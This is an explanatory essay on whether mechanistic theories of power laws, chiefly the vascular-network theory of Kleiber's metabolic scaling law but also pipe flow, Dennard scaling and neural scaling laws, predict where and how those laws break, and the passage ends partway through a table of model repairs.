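# How well mechanistic theories of empirical power laws predict where they break

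## What a power law is, and the ways one can stop holding

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where a and b are constants, so one quantity varies as a fixed power of the other. Under Kleiber's law, an animal's resting metabolic rate rises roughly as the 3/4 power of its body mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy at rest. Dennard scaling relates a transistor's voltage, speed and power use to its size. Neural scaling laws relate a neural network's errors to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. Researchers have mechanistic theories for all three, which derive the power law from a described process rather than only fitting it to measurements. People also extrapolate all three laws beyond the measured range, so it matters whether a theory of why a law holds can also predict where it will fail.

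Forecasters of AI progress care whether power laws hold because many of their projections rely on a language model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking loss is key to understanding AI progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss figures have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. That comparison tracks loss over time, not against compute or data, so it cannot show by itself whether any power law has bent.

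### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms of both sides of y = a·x^b gives log y = log a + b·log x, so a power law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. The exponent b is the slope of that line. If b is 2, y rises a hundredfold when x rises tenfold, and if b is −0.5, y falls to a tenth when x rises a hundredfold. The coefficient a is the value of y at x = 1, and changing it moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

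*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) hypothesizes that changes to a network's architecture or to the details of its data affect only the coefficients of its scaling laws, not the exponents. If so, a better design gives a one-time gain, and each further tenfold increase in size brings the same proportional improvement as before.

Real measurements rarely lie on a perfectly straight line, so it helps to have a word for the slope at a single point. This is the local exponent: roughly, the percentage change in y for a one percent change in x. It stays constant only if the relation is a pure power law. Where it changes along the range, the line has curvature, convex if the slope rises and concave if it falls. (A falling line that flattens out is convex, since its slope rises from a negative number toward zero. A rising line that flattens out is concave.)

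A single power law can fit the data well even when the local exponent changes across the range. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained small networks of 18 sizes, five times each, to sort images into 100 classes. For a plain design, a power law with exponent −0.156 fits the error rate well (R² = 0.965), but the local exponent is about −0.23 between the two smallest networks and about −0.10 between the two largest. For MobileNetV2, a design meant to run with little computation, the local exponent shrinks to −0.006 at the top of the range, where more than doubling the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) lowered the error rate only from 29.99 to 29.85 percent.

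### How a floor imitates a failing law

The local exponent can shrink while the underlying power law still holds. For example, y = 1 + 10·x^(−0.5) is a power law plus a constant.

| x | y | Local exponent of y | y − 1 | Local exponent of y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.45 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The constant 1 is a floor that y approaches but never crosses. The local exponent of y is −0.5 times the fraction of y that lies above the floor, and that fraction shrinks as x grows. A log-log plot of y therefore flattens, even though y − 1 follows a perfect power law throughout. A straight line drawn on that plot through the values at x = 1 and x = 100 would predict y = 0.36 at x = 10,000, which is impossible because it is well below the floor.

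In practice the analyst has to estimate the floor, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the estimate can distort the exponent. In the example, the true exponent between x = 100 and x = 10,000 is −0.5, but subtracting 0.9 instead of the true value of 1 gives an average slope of −0.37, and subtracting 1.05 gives −0.64. A floor is also hard to detect by eye. *Power-law ansatz in complex systems* (2015) explains mathematically why the sum of two power laws looks so much like a single one, and a power law with a floor is such a sum, with one of the two exponents equal to zero.

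In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a constant plus a power law to the loss of neural networks that generate images, video and solutions to mathematical problems. They interpreted the constant, or floor, as the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because the data are unpredictable. The power law describes the rest, the reducible loss. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their fit was 3.12 + (N/80)^(−0.24), where N is the number of parameters. On this formula, the loss of a billion-parameter model is only about 0.02 above the floor. The local exponent of its total loss is about −0.0015, although the reducible loss is still falling with an exponent of −0.24.

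Two further findings in the same work complicate any forecast of a plateau, a break after which more input brings almost no change. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify pictures, larger models kept improving at classification even past the size where the generating loss had levelled off. They also could not meaningfully estimate the loss floor for language, the case forecasters care about most, from the 2020 data.

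### Five kinds of break

A break is any departure from the fitted power law. The line may flatten or steepen, or a condition the law depended on may no longer hold. Five kinds of break recur, and they require different responses.

A floor is the mildest way a power law can stop holding, because the underlying law still holds once the floor is subtracted. For example, some of the next words in a text are a matter of chance, so a language model's prediction error can't fall to zero however large the model grows.

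A finite-size effect appears when a derivation is exact only for an infinitely large system. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, showed that the leading theory of Kleiber's law yields the exponent 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. Over the actual size range of mammals, the same assumptions produce a gentle curve, and a straight line fitted to it has a slope of 0.81. The difference between the infinite and actual cases is the finite-size correction. Small language models have a similar problem. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the parameters that turn tokens into numbers grow only as the cube root of all the others, so they make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. A slope fitted to small models is therefore a local exponent that does not hold for larger models.

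Some derivations contain a quantity that does not scale. Under Dennard scaling, engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, but the thermal energy of the electrons depends on temperature and does not shrink with them. Such a fixed quantity can be negligible for decades and then dominate.

A power law can also stop holding because an input runs out. One common formula for the loss is L = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L∞ is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants. If data stops growing while models keep getting larger, the term in N approaches zero and the loss levels off at L∞ + B·D^(−β). This plateau looks like a floor on a graph, but more data would lower it.

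Finally, the system can enter a different regime, and the new line may be steeper than the old one. The pressure needed to drive water through a pipe rises in proportion to the water's speed until eddies form. Osborne Reynolds found in *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances* (1883) that the pressure in lead pipes then rose as the 1.722 power of the speed.

The shape of a curve is often not enough to tell which kind of break has occurred. MobileNetV2 plateaued near 30 percent error, but the plain network reached 24.7 percent on the same images with a quarter as many parameters. The plateau therefore came from MobileNetV2's design or training, not from a limit in the task, such as images too blurred to classify.

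### Fitting a law and deriving one

To fit a law, an analyst picks a formula and adjusts its constants until the curve passes close to the data. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws for neural networks and concluded that the choice of equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each change the fitted law and the study's conclusions. The range of values also complicates the fit. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) observes that few empirical phenomena follow a power law over all values. A shallow slope makes a power law harder to distinguish from other curves. With the exponent of about −0.076 that Alnemari and colleagues quote for language models, a ten-million-fold increase in size lowers the loss by a factor of only 3.4.

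A fitted curve can sometimes predict a break. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) presents a formula that joins several power-law segments, and reports that it extrapolates quite accurately, often with only a few breaks. A smooth break bends the line well before the slope has fully changed, so a fit can detect the early part of the bend. But the constants that locate each break are estimated from the data points, and a sharp break beyond the last point doesn't affect those data.

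A derivation also provides a list of conditions it depends on. Savage and colleagues count eight assumptions in the theory of Kleiber's law, among them that capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, are the same in every species of mammal. An anatomist can check that in a whale without measuring the whale's metabolic rate. If one of the conditions must fail at some size, and researchers can calculate or measure that size separately, the theory predicts where the law should end, even if every data point so far fits the law.

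This advantage depends on having the right theory, and a matching exponent is weak evidence of that, since different mechanisms can produce the same power law. A derivation can also easily become a fit. Alnemari and colleagues derived the slope of their error curves from how quickly the variation in the images falls off from the most important patterns to the least, and how efficiently a network turns parameters into capacity. They measured the first and used a standard estimate for the second, which gave a slope of −0.225, steeper than the observed slope for either network design. They then calculated the efficiencies that would have produced the observed slopes (0.35 and 0.24 instead of 0.5), so the resulting agreement was no longer a test of the theory. The derivation also assumes that there are always finer patterns to learn, so it includes no plateau, although MobileNetV2 reached one.

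### Four questions for a theory

Metabolism, transistors and neural networks have little in common as subjects, but the same four questions apply to the theory of each:

1. Did the theory predict a break at all?
2. In which direction did it predict that the line would bend?
3. At what point?
4. Did a workaround, a change of design that removes or delays the break, move it?

Pipe flow is a good test case because Reynolds investigated the law and its condition separately. The equations of fluid motion gave a resistance proportional to speed for water moving without eddies. Engineers already knew that resistance in large pipes rose roughly as the square of the speed, so the theory can't be credited with predicting that the linear law would break. It did supply the condition for the law to hold, the absence of eddies, and Reynolds could see directly when that condition failed. He sent a thin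 streak of dye through glass tubes. At low speeds the streak stayed straight along the whole tube, but at a certain speed it suddenly broke up and filled the rest of the tube with colour.

The theory did not predict the direction of the change. Reynolds wrote that it gave no clue to why the resistance of eddying water should grow as the square of its speed, and he obtained the exponent of 1.722 by measurement. The exponent also differed between pipes, since Henry Darcy's earlier measurements on cast-iron pipes gave 1.92.

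Without solving the equations, Reynolds found from them that the point of failure should depend on a single quantity, the density times the speed times the pipe's radius, divided by the viscosity. A pipe half as wide should therefore allow twice the speed before eddies appeared, and his experiments agreed. He had to measure the critical value of this quantity.

Reynolds could keep the flow steady at higher speeds by letting the water in the tank rest for hours and then drawing it smoothly into the tube. The flow stayed steady up to about six times the speed below which eddies already in a pipe die away.

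## The network theory of metabolic rate and the dispute over its derivation

Reynolds started from equations of fluid motion that physicists already trusted, whereas Kleiber's law was only a fit to measurements. It replaced an older argument for a different exponent.

### From the surface law to the 3/4 law

The older argument starts from the fact that an animal at a steady temperature must lose heat as fast as its metabolism produces it. At rest, most of that heat leaves through the body's surface. If large and small animals have the same shape and density, surface area grows as the 2/3 power of mass, so resting metabolic rate should too. Kleiber's *Body size and metabolism* (1932) traced this "surface law" to a formulation by Robiquet and Tillaye in 1839. The physiologist Max Rubner revived it in 1883, and Whitfield writes in *Moving the Line* that it was dogma by the late 1920s.

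Max Kleiber was a Swiss agricultural chemist who, as Smil recounts, joined the University of California at Davis in 1929 to study the energy metabolism of animals. Davis wanted the work because a farmer who knows how metabolism changes with size can calculate how much feed a cow needs. Kleiber's 1932 data covered 13 species of mammals with average masses from 0.15 to 679 kilograms. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz refitted the data in *Re-examination of the “3/4-law” of Metabolism* (2001) and got an exponent of 0.738. Over that range of masses, using an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3 changes the predicted ratio between the heaviest and the lightest animal's metabolic rate by a factor of only about two.

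Dodds and colleagues also traced how a number near 0.73 became 3/4. In 1945 Samuel Brody published metabolic rates for 67 mammals and an exponent of 0.73, but 32 of the points were artificial. Most of these came from earlier fitted equations, and Brody had adjusted a few for the animals' activity. In 1960 Axel Hemmingsen plotted 15 mammals, mostly from Brody's data, and drew a line with a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had established that value. He did not compute the best fit. Researchers then settled on 3/4 as the standard because a simple fraction was more convenient. Kleiber preferred 3/4 partly because it made slide-rule calculations easier.

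### How well the data support 3/4

Dodds and colleagues took 2/3 as their null hypothesis because deriving it requires only simple geometry. They tested 2/3 and 3/4 on the classic data sets and on two larger compilations, and rejected an exponent if chance alone would produce a slope at least as far from it as the observed one less than 1 percent of the time.

| Data | Species | Fitted exponent | 2/3 | 3/4 |
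|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's mammals | 13 | 0.738 | rejected | not rejected |
| Larger compilation, mammals up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | not rejected | rejected |
| Larger compilation, mammals above 10 kg | 34 | 0.877 | rejected | rejected |
| Larger compilation, all mammals | 391 | 0.710 | rejected | rejected |
| Birds | 398 | 0.664 | not rejected | rejected |

For Kleiber's 13 points, their test rejects 2/3 but not 3/4, so it does not support their summary that pure 3/4 scaling is absent from all these data sets. A second test looked for any trend with body mass that remained after removing the power law, and it did not reject 2/3 for the full set of mammals. The evidence against 3/4 is much firmer for birds and small mammals than for mammals as a whole.

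Small species make up 357 of the 391 mammals, so they largely determine any line fitted to the whole set. West and Brown (2004), in *Life's Universal Scaling Laws*, describe a larger compilation in which they and their collaborators gave equal weight to all sizes and found a best single exponent of 0.74. If the local exponent rises with body mass, as both groups suspected, the two results don't conflict, because the best single exponent then depends on which animals one counts.

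### The derivation, step by step

In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a derivation of the 3/4 exponent from the layout of blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch to reach every part of the body, that the capillaries at the ends of the network are the same in every species, and that natural selection has minimized the energy needed to move the blood.

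The argument starts from a network in which each vessel splits into n smaller ones at every level, from the aorta (the main artery leaving the heart) down to the animal's N capillaries.

1. *Metabolic rate follows the number of capillaries.* A given volume of blood carries a fixed amount of oxygen, so metabolic rate is proportional to the flow of blood. All of that blood passes through the capillaries. If one capillary carries the same flow in a mouse as in an elephant, metabolic rate is proportional to N.

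2. *Each branch is n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.* Imagine a sphere around every vessel, with the vessel's length as its diameter. The theory requires the spheres at one level to add up to the same volume as the spheres at the next. One parent's length cubed must therefore equal n times a branch's length cubed.

3. *Each branch has n^(−1/2) times its parent's radius.* The heart pumps in pulses, and a pulse wastes energy if part of it bounces back from a junction. The reflection vanishes when the branches together have the same cross-sectional area as the parent. The parent's radius squared then equals n times a branch's radius squared.

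4. *The large vessels hold most of the blood.* Every level has the same total cross-section, so the volume at a level depends only on the length of its vessels, and each level holds n^(−1/3) times as much as the one above it. Counting back up from the capillaries, the aorta has N times the cross-section of a capillary and N^(1/3) times its length, so it has N^(4/3) times its volume. In a large network the total blood volume is nearly a fixed multiple of the aorta's volume, so it too grows as N^(4/3).

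5. *Blood is a fixed share of body mass.* Mass therefore grows as N^(4/3), the number of capillaries as mass to the 3/4, and metabolic rate with it.

The arithmetic is easiest with n = 8, where each branch is half as long as its parent. Adding one level at the top of the network gives eight times as many capillaries. The new aorta has eight times the cross-section and twice the length of the old one, so the animal needs about 16 times as much blood and has 16 times the mass. Its metabolic rate rises eightfold, and 8 is 16 to the power 3/4.

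The 3 in the exponent comes from the three dimensions of space, through the cube in step 2. In d dimensions the same argument gives d/(d + 1), so a flat animal would have an exponent of 2/3. The argument also implies that capillaries are sparser in larger animals. If one animal is 10,000 times as heavy as another, each of its capillaries supplies ten times as much tissue.

Step 3 does not apply to the smallest vessels, where viscosity damps out the pulse and friction is least when the radius shrinks by a factor of n^(−1/3) at each level. The total cross-section then grows at each level, which slows the blood enough for oxygen to pass through the capillary walls. If the whole network were like this, every level would hold the same volume of blood and metabolic rate would grow almost in proportion to mass. In the theory, every mammal has the same number of these viscous levels, so they matter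 less in larger animals. This is one source of the finite-size correction.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Etienne, Apol and Olff (2006), in *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism*, rebuilt the derivation to see which assumptions it needs. They found that it doesn't need two of its best-known ones. The network doesn't have to be self-similar, with the same branching ratio n at every level, and energy doesn't have to be at a minimum if one simply assumes that branching preserves cross-sectional area.

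The remaining assumptions are close to those West and Brown had listed two years earlier: a network that fills space in the sense of step 2, capillaries of fixed size, area-preserving branching, and a blood volume proportional to mass. Etienne and colleagues add the link in step 1 between metabolic rate and blood flow. If any of these assumptions fails, the exponent can change.

The exponent of metabolic rate depends directly on the rule for branch lengths. If each branch is n^(−g) times as long as its parent and everything else stays the same, blood volume grows as N^(1+g) and the exponent becomes 1/(1 + g). This equals 3/4 only if g is 1/3.

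### Does minimizing energy lead to 3/4?

West, Brown and Enquist had presented the geometry of the network as the outcome of natural selection, and Dodds and colleagues checked this by redoing the minimization. For steady flow they recovered the n^(−1/3) rule for radii, where n is the number of branches each vessel splits into. But they found that under this rule every level has the same resistance whatever its n, so the network that wastes the least energy can split its vessels in two at one level and in three at the next. This refutes the claim to have proved that the network is self-similar, but it does little to weaken the case for the exponent, which doesn't depend on self-similarity.

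The theory did worse for pulsing flow. Dodds and colleagues minimized the network's total impedance, its resistance to pulsing flow, while letting both vessel radius and wall thickness vary. The solution had a negative wall thickness, equal to −1/5 of the radius. When they instead assumed that thickness is proportional to radius, the radii shrank by a factor of n^(−5/12) per level and the exponent of metabolic rate was 6/7.

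West and Brown answered in 2004 that Dodds and colleagues had minimized the wrong quantity. The heart loses energy both to friction and to pulses reflected at junctions. Dodds and colleagues had not required the impedances on the two sides of a junction to match, so their solution allowed reflections. When the impedances match, the total cross-sectional area of the vessels stays the same across each junction, and the exponent is again 3/4.

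*Testing the metabolic theory of ecology*, a 2012 review by Price, Weitz and colleagues, suggests that each side was partly right. The review carries some weight because its thirteen authors include Dodds, Weitz and Etienne as well as Van Savage, a collaborator of West and Brown. Price and colleagues accept that matching impedances leads to area-preserving branching if reflections cause most of the energy loss. They also say that nobody knew how to set up a well-posed minimization for pulsing flow through the whole network. So the geometry does imply an exponent of 3/4 for an infinitely large animal, but nobody had yet proved that minimizing energy forces the network to have that geometry.

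### The quarrel over service volumes

Kozlowski and Konarzewski (2004) raised a different objection in *Is West, Brown and Enquist’s model of allometric scaling mathematically correct*, arguing that the model's assumptions contradict each other. If the spheres of step 2 fill the body, and the spheres around the capillaries have a fixed size because capillaries have a fixed length, then the number of capillaries must be proportional to body mass. Metabolic rate would then also be proportional to body mass, giving an exponent of 1.

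They illustrated the problem with imaginary animals whose vessels each split into five. Going from seven generations of branching to nine multiplies the number of capillaries by 25 and the volume of blood by about 74. If body mass is proportional to the number of capillaries, blood takes up 6 percent of the smallest animal in their example and 53 percent of the largest, which has eleven generations. In a somewhat larger animal, blood would have to take up more than 100 percent of the body.

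Brown, West and Enquist (2005), in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling*, replied that their critics had misread the assumption. In the theory, they said, the capillary itself is fixed, but the amount of tissue it serves grows as the 1/4 power of body mass. They kept the critics' example but changed the body masses so that blood remained a constant share of the body. The animal with 25 times as many capillaries then weighs about 74 times as much, and 74 to the power 3/4 is roughly 25.

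Both sides therefore agreed that blood volume grows as the 4/3 power of the number of capillaries, but they disagreed about which of the two is proportional to body mass. Brown and colleagues said blood volume is. In mammals and birds, blood volume scales with body mass with an exponent very close to 1, which supports their position and rebuts the objection that the model cannot yield a 3/4 exponent.

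The critics still had a point about step 2, as Etienne and colleagues explain. The original derivation described each sphere as the "service volume" of its vessel, meaning the tissue that the vessel supplies. If capillaries have a fixed length, the total volume of their spheres grows only as the 3/4 power of mass, so the spheres cannot fill the body in both small and large animals. The contradiction disappears only if the spheres no longer represent tissue, but then the rule that their total volume stays the same from level to level is just a statement about geometry. Etienne and colleagues find that rule plausible but say it has little theoretical support. Brown and colleagues replied that service volumes vary, but they did not explain the fixed spheres, so the rule that produces the 3 in the 3/4 exponent lost its original justification.

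### Does the network limit an animal at rest?

Kleiber's law describes animals at rest, and Kozlowski and Konarzewski doubted that blood supply limits metabolism in that state. Warm-blooded animals usually have a metabolic rate four or five times their resting rate, and a flying insect's is 15 to 100 times its resting rate. A network that can deliver this much more has ample spare capacity at rest. Dodds and colleagues had questioned step 1 for a related reason. Not all capillaries deliver oxygen at once in a resting animal, so their number more likely scales with the maximum metabolic rate.

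Brown and colleagues conceded part of this, writing that nobody had modelled in detail how mammals redirect their blood during activity. They suggested that natural selection had tuned the network for the everyday life of wild animals, whose metabolic rates also scale as the 3/4 power of mass, and they questioned how relevant resting rates were. They left the matter open for animals at full exertion, but noted that the exponent there appears to be above 3/4. *The fractal geometry of nutrient exchange surfaces does not provide an explanation* (Painter, 2005) cites an estimate of 0.872 from the physiologist Ewald Weibel and colleagues, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.812 to 0.931.

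The most damaging objection concerns metabolic rate during full exertion. Blood supply most plausibly limits metabolism in that state, yet the measured exponent differs from the one the theory explains. This undermines the claim that the network's geometry explains the scaling law, without disputing the geometry itself.

Kozlowski and Konarzewski also challenged, with mixed success, the theory's application beyond mammals. They pointed out that a plant's water vessels run side by side and diverge, rather than splitting as arteries do. Brown and colleagues could answer that their separate 1999 model for plants includes these bundles and treats the leaf stalk as the terminal unit. Kozlowski and Konarzewski also noted that insects grow partly by repeating similar networks of air tubes in each body segment, and that the tubes grow toward tissue short of oxygen, which suggests that supply adjusts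 to demand. The reply on insects was weaker. Brown and colleagues had claimed with their 1997 derivation to predict the essential features of the tubes through which insects breathe, but they responded that they had never presented a model of the insect system and that its design remained a testable hypothesis.

### The argument from a fourth dimension

Painter himself was criticizing a different argument for the same exponent. In *The Fourth Dimension of Life* (1999), West, Brown and Enquist proposed that fractal networks in effect give organisms a fourth spatial dimension. They reasoned that evolution maximizes the surface through which the body exchanges oxygen and nutrients. At its most crumpled, this surface fills space, and its area grows as the cube of an internal length. They took the organism's volume to be this area times another length, so volume grows as the fourth power of length,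 and area grows as the 3/4 power of volume.

Painter tested the 1999 argument on a branching network that supplies a cube. Doubling the cube's edge multiplies its volume by 8, and the area of a surface that fills the cube also grows eightfold. The argument implies that the volume grows 16-fold, which is impossible in three-dimensional space, because it mistakenly multiplies the area of the surface by a length. This is like calculating a cylinder's volume by multiplying its length by the area of its outer surface instead of its cross-section. Correcting the error leads to a metabolic rate proportional to mass.

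Dodds and colleagues had already obtained an exponent of 1 from the same argument, although Painter disagreed with their diagnosis. The objection is sound, and the reply by Brown and colleagues, which dealt only with Kozlowski and Konarzewski, does not answer it. But Painter's result does not apply to the 1997 derivation, which uses ordinary lengths, areas and volumes and no fourth dimension.

### What anatomists had checked by 2012

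Most studies of the theory had compared its predictions with data. Price and colleagues argued for testing its assumptions as well, and compiled existing anatomical measurements. The table combines their findings with Etienne and colleagues' analysis of the conditions needed to derive the exponent.

| Assumption for mammals | Does 3/4 need it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels form a hierarchy | Yes | True at most levels, though large vessels also have side branches |
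| Vessels at one level are identical | It simplifies the sum | Largely untested |
| Every vessel splits into the same number | No | The number varies considerably |
| Lengths shrink by n^(−1/3) | Yes, at least roughly | Significant deviations in humans, pigs, dogs, cats and rats |
| Large vessels preserve cross-sectional area | Yes | Supported in networks with many levels, weaker in others |
| Only capillaries release oxygen | Yes | A reasonable assumption |
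| Capillaries are the same in all species | Yes | Their dimensions rise weakly with body mass, with an exponent of about 1/12 |
| Blood volume is proportional to mass | Yes | The measured exponent is very close to 1 |

Price and colleagues concluded that the blood vessels of mammals mostly do not meet the theory's strict assumptions. Some violations matter more than others. The change in capillary size with body mass has only a small effect on the predicted exponent, though it appears to be a clear violation. If both the length and the radius of capillaries grow as the 1/12 power of body mass, and blood moves through them at the same speed in all species, the formula of Etienne and colleagues gives an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.75.

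The theory tolerates much less error in the vessel lengths. When every vessel splits in two, it requires each branch to be 79 percent as long as its parent. If the average were 71 percent, the same derivation would give an exponent of 2/3, which the surface law predicts for entirely different reasons.

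## What the network theory predicted about departures from its own law

The network theory predicts an exponent of exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal. For real animals, the theory's assumptions determine which way the line curves, without any fitting to metabolic rates. The direction of the curve is therefore a harder test of the theory than the exponent, which biologists had known for decades before anyone derived it.

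### Why the law needs an infinite animal

The curve comes mainly from the small, viscous vessels, where every level of branching holds the same volume of blood. The theory assumes that the heart's pulse disappears at a fixed vessel radius, which implies that all mammals have the same number of viscous levels.

Those levels together hold a volume of blood proportional to the number of capillaries, and so to the metabolic rate B. The large vessels add a volume that grows as B^(4/3). Body mass M is proportional to the total, which gives the formula that Savage and colleagues analysed:

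M = c0·B + c1·B^(4/3)

Here c0 and c1 are constants. Raising B by 1 percent raises the first term by 1 percent and the second by 4/3 percent. If s is the second term's share of the total, mass rises by 1 + s/3 percent, so the local exponent of metabolic rate is 1/(1 + s/3). In a very small animal, s is close to 0 and the exponent is close to 1. Where the two terms are equal, the exponent is 6/7, or about 0.86. As mass rises, s approaches 1 and the exponent falls toward 3/4 without reaching it, so the line is concave.

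How far real mammals are from the limit depends on the number of viscous levels. West, Brown and Enquist calculated that there are 24 such levels if each vessel splits in two. A capillary has a radius of about 4 micrometres, and vessel radius grows 256-fold over 24 levels, so the pulse should die out in vessels about 1 millimetre in radius. A shrew, the smallest mammal, would have 25 levels in all and a pulse only in its aorta.

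Savage and colleagues generated artificial networks with these numbers, ranging from a shrew's network to one with 100 million times as much blood. They fitted a straight line, as biologists do with real species. The line's slope, 0.81, is the theory's corrected prediction for mammals. It lies outside the confidence intervals of the exponents that researchers had measured for mammals at rest.

Clarke (2025), in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, points out that the 1997 paper limited the 3/4 exponent to large animals and predicted a steeper slope in small ones. So the theory predicted a break and its direction from the start. The 1997 paper did not calculate how large the effect would be, and most later studies took 3/4 as the prediction for animals of every size.

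### The number that sets the direction

The bend reverses if every vessel follows the rule for large vessels, which keeps the total cross-section constant from one level to the next. Each level then holds less blood than the level above it, and in a big animal the total blood volume is close to a fixed multiple of the aorta's volume. A small animal has fewer levels, so its total is below that multiple. In this theory, less blood means less body mass for the same number of capillaries. The small animal therefore has a higher metabolic rate for its mass than the 3/4 line implies, and the local exponent is below 3/4. The effect is small, with a fitted slope of 0.743 in one of Savage and colleagues' examples, and no network of this kind gave a slope as low as 2/3.

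Viscous levels add blood and have the opposite effect. For vessels that split in two, c0 in the formula is proportional to the number of viscous levels minus 3.85, so the line is concave with four or more such levels and convex with three or fewer.

Savage and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt the figure of 24, which came from a calculation rather than a count of vessels. The calculation compares the vessels' resistance to pulsing and to steady flow, when it should compare the energy lost to each. It ignores how the pulse weakens as it travels through the arteries. The result is also very sensitive to capillary dimensions, for which published values differ by as much as a factor of two.

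Despite these doubts, the true number of viscous levels is still far above three. Blood moves much faster in the aorta than in the capillaries, so the total cross-section has to widen somewhere, and three viscous levels would only halve the speed. Measurements of small vessels also fit the viscous rule. Savage and colleagues found that spreading the transition over 12 or 24 levels raised the predicted exponent a little, and that letting the smaller vessels split into three, four or five lowered it, though never to 3/4. The model as its creators stated it firmly predicts a concave line.

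### The curve in the data

Savage and colleagues had already seen signs of the opposite curve when they sorted 626 mammals by size, as Dodds and colleagues had suspected. The decisive analysis is by Kolokotrones, Savage and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling*. They used resting metabolic rates for 637 species of mammals, spanning six orders of magnitude in mass, from a compilation by the zoologist Brian McNab. They left out the orca, in case one very large animal distorted the result, and fitted a quadratic:

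log B = b0 + b1·log M + b2·(log M)²

A pure power law has b2 = 0. A positive b2 makes the line convex, and a negative one makes it concave. The estimate was +0.032, about six standard errors above zero. After a correction for body temperature, which was possible for 447 species, b2 was still positive at 0.029. It remained significant when the analysis allowed for shared ancestry, habitat, climate and diet. The curve without the temperature correction also predicted the metabolic rates of the orca and the Asian elephant well, though neither species was used to fit it.

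With the temperature correction, the local exponent rises from 0.57 for the smallest mammals in the data to 0.87 for the largest. The table compares the published fit with the slopes from the theory's formula, assuming 24 viscous levels and a smallest mammal of 1 gram.

| Body mass | Local exponent in the theory | Local exponent in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 100 g | 0.85 | 0.65 |
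| 1 kg | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 10 kg | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 100 kg | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The two columns agree only around the size of a small dog, where they cross.

This failure barely shows in the usual measure of fit. A straight line explains 95.8 percent of the variation in metabolic rate, and the quadratic explains 96.1 percent. Most of the variation comes from the wide range of body masses, and any line with roughly the right slope captures it. The curvature is still large enough to matter, because over six orders of magnitude in mass the fitted curve ends up about a factor of two above a straight line that touches it in the middle. An analyst who compared only the quality of the fits might reasonably have kept the power law. But the theory predicted the sign of b2, so an improvement in fit of only 0.3 percentage points was enough to count against it.

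The curve also explains much of the long dispute over whether the exponent is 2/3 or 3/4. With the published coefficients, the slope reaches 2/3 at about 160 grams and 3/4 at about 4 kilograms. A straight line fitted to curved data has roughly the curve's slope at the average logarithm of mass, so a data set with few large mammals gives a lower exponent. Kolokotrones and colleagues checked this against eight earlier data sets and could predict each one's exponent from their curve and three summary statistics of its body masses.

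MacKay raised the physicist's usual objection to a quadratic, that nothing in nature suggests one. MacKay also noted that the linear term b1 depends on the unit of mass, and that choosing another unit can make it vanish. Deeds, Savage and Fontana (2011), in *Curvature in metabolic scaling: A reply to MacKay*, answered that the quadratic is a statistical tool for detecting curvature and does not claim to explain it. They added that b2 is the same in any unit. Both answers are right, and the finding about the sign stands. *Scaling up the curvature of mammalian metabolism* goes further and suggests giving the central equation of metabolic theory a curved form.

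Heart and breathing rates provide a smaller test of the same correction. The theory ties both to metabolic rate, so with the corrected exponent they should fall as about the −0.27 power of body mass, approaching −1/4 in large animals. Savage and colleagues found that the exponent for heart rate changed from −0.33 over the smallest three orders of magnitude in mass to −0.25 over six. The exponent for breathing rate changed from −0.64 over two orders of magnitude to −0.26 over seven. Both shifts are in the predicted direction but far too large, especially for breathing. There are only 26 data points for heart rate and 22 for breathing rate, so neither result can outweigh the evidence from 637 species.

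### A prediction that changed sign

Between the 1997 paper and the 2008 calculation, two of the theory's creators reversed its prediction for small mammals. In *The origin of allometric scaling laws in biology*, West and Brown (2005) argued that small mammals lose relatively more energy to friction in their vessels, so they must raise their metabolic rates to keep the blood moving. The exponent should therefore drop below 3/4 toward the smallest mammals, "as observed". They cited two papers for this observation, one of them by Dodds and colleagues.

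Clarke calls this the exact opposite of the original prediction and says it now matches the data. It is not a forecast, because the observation came first. It also fits poorly with the rest of the theory. In the same article, West and Brown say that as a mammal shrinks, the pulse disappears, all branching follows the viscous rule, and metabolic rate becomes proportional to mass. Both statements can hold only if the slope falls below 3/4 through the small mammals and then jumps to 1 at the smallest. Savage and colleagues showed three years later that summing the vessel volumes instead gives a slope that rises smoothly to 1.

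### Repairs that bend the line both ways

Kolokotrones and colleagues tried three changes to the model.

| Version of the model | Curvature | Fit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original: viscous levels fixed in number, counted from the capillaries | Concave | Poor |
| Different geometry for the large vessels | Concave | Wrong sign |
| Transition a fixed number of levels from the heart | Convex | Almost as poor as the original |
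| Transition at a constant fraction of the levels | Convex | Nearly as good as the quadratic |

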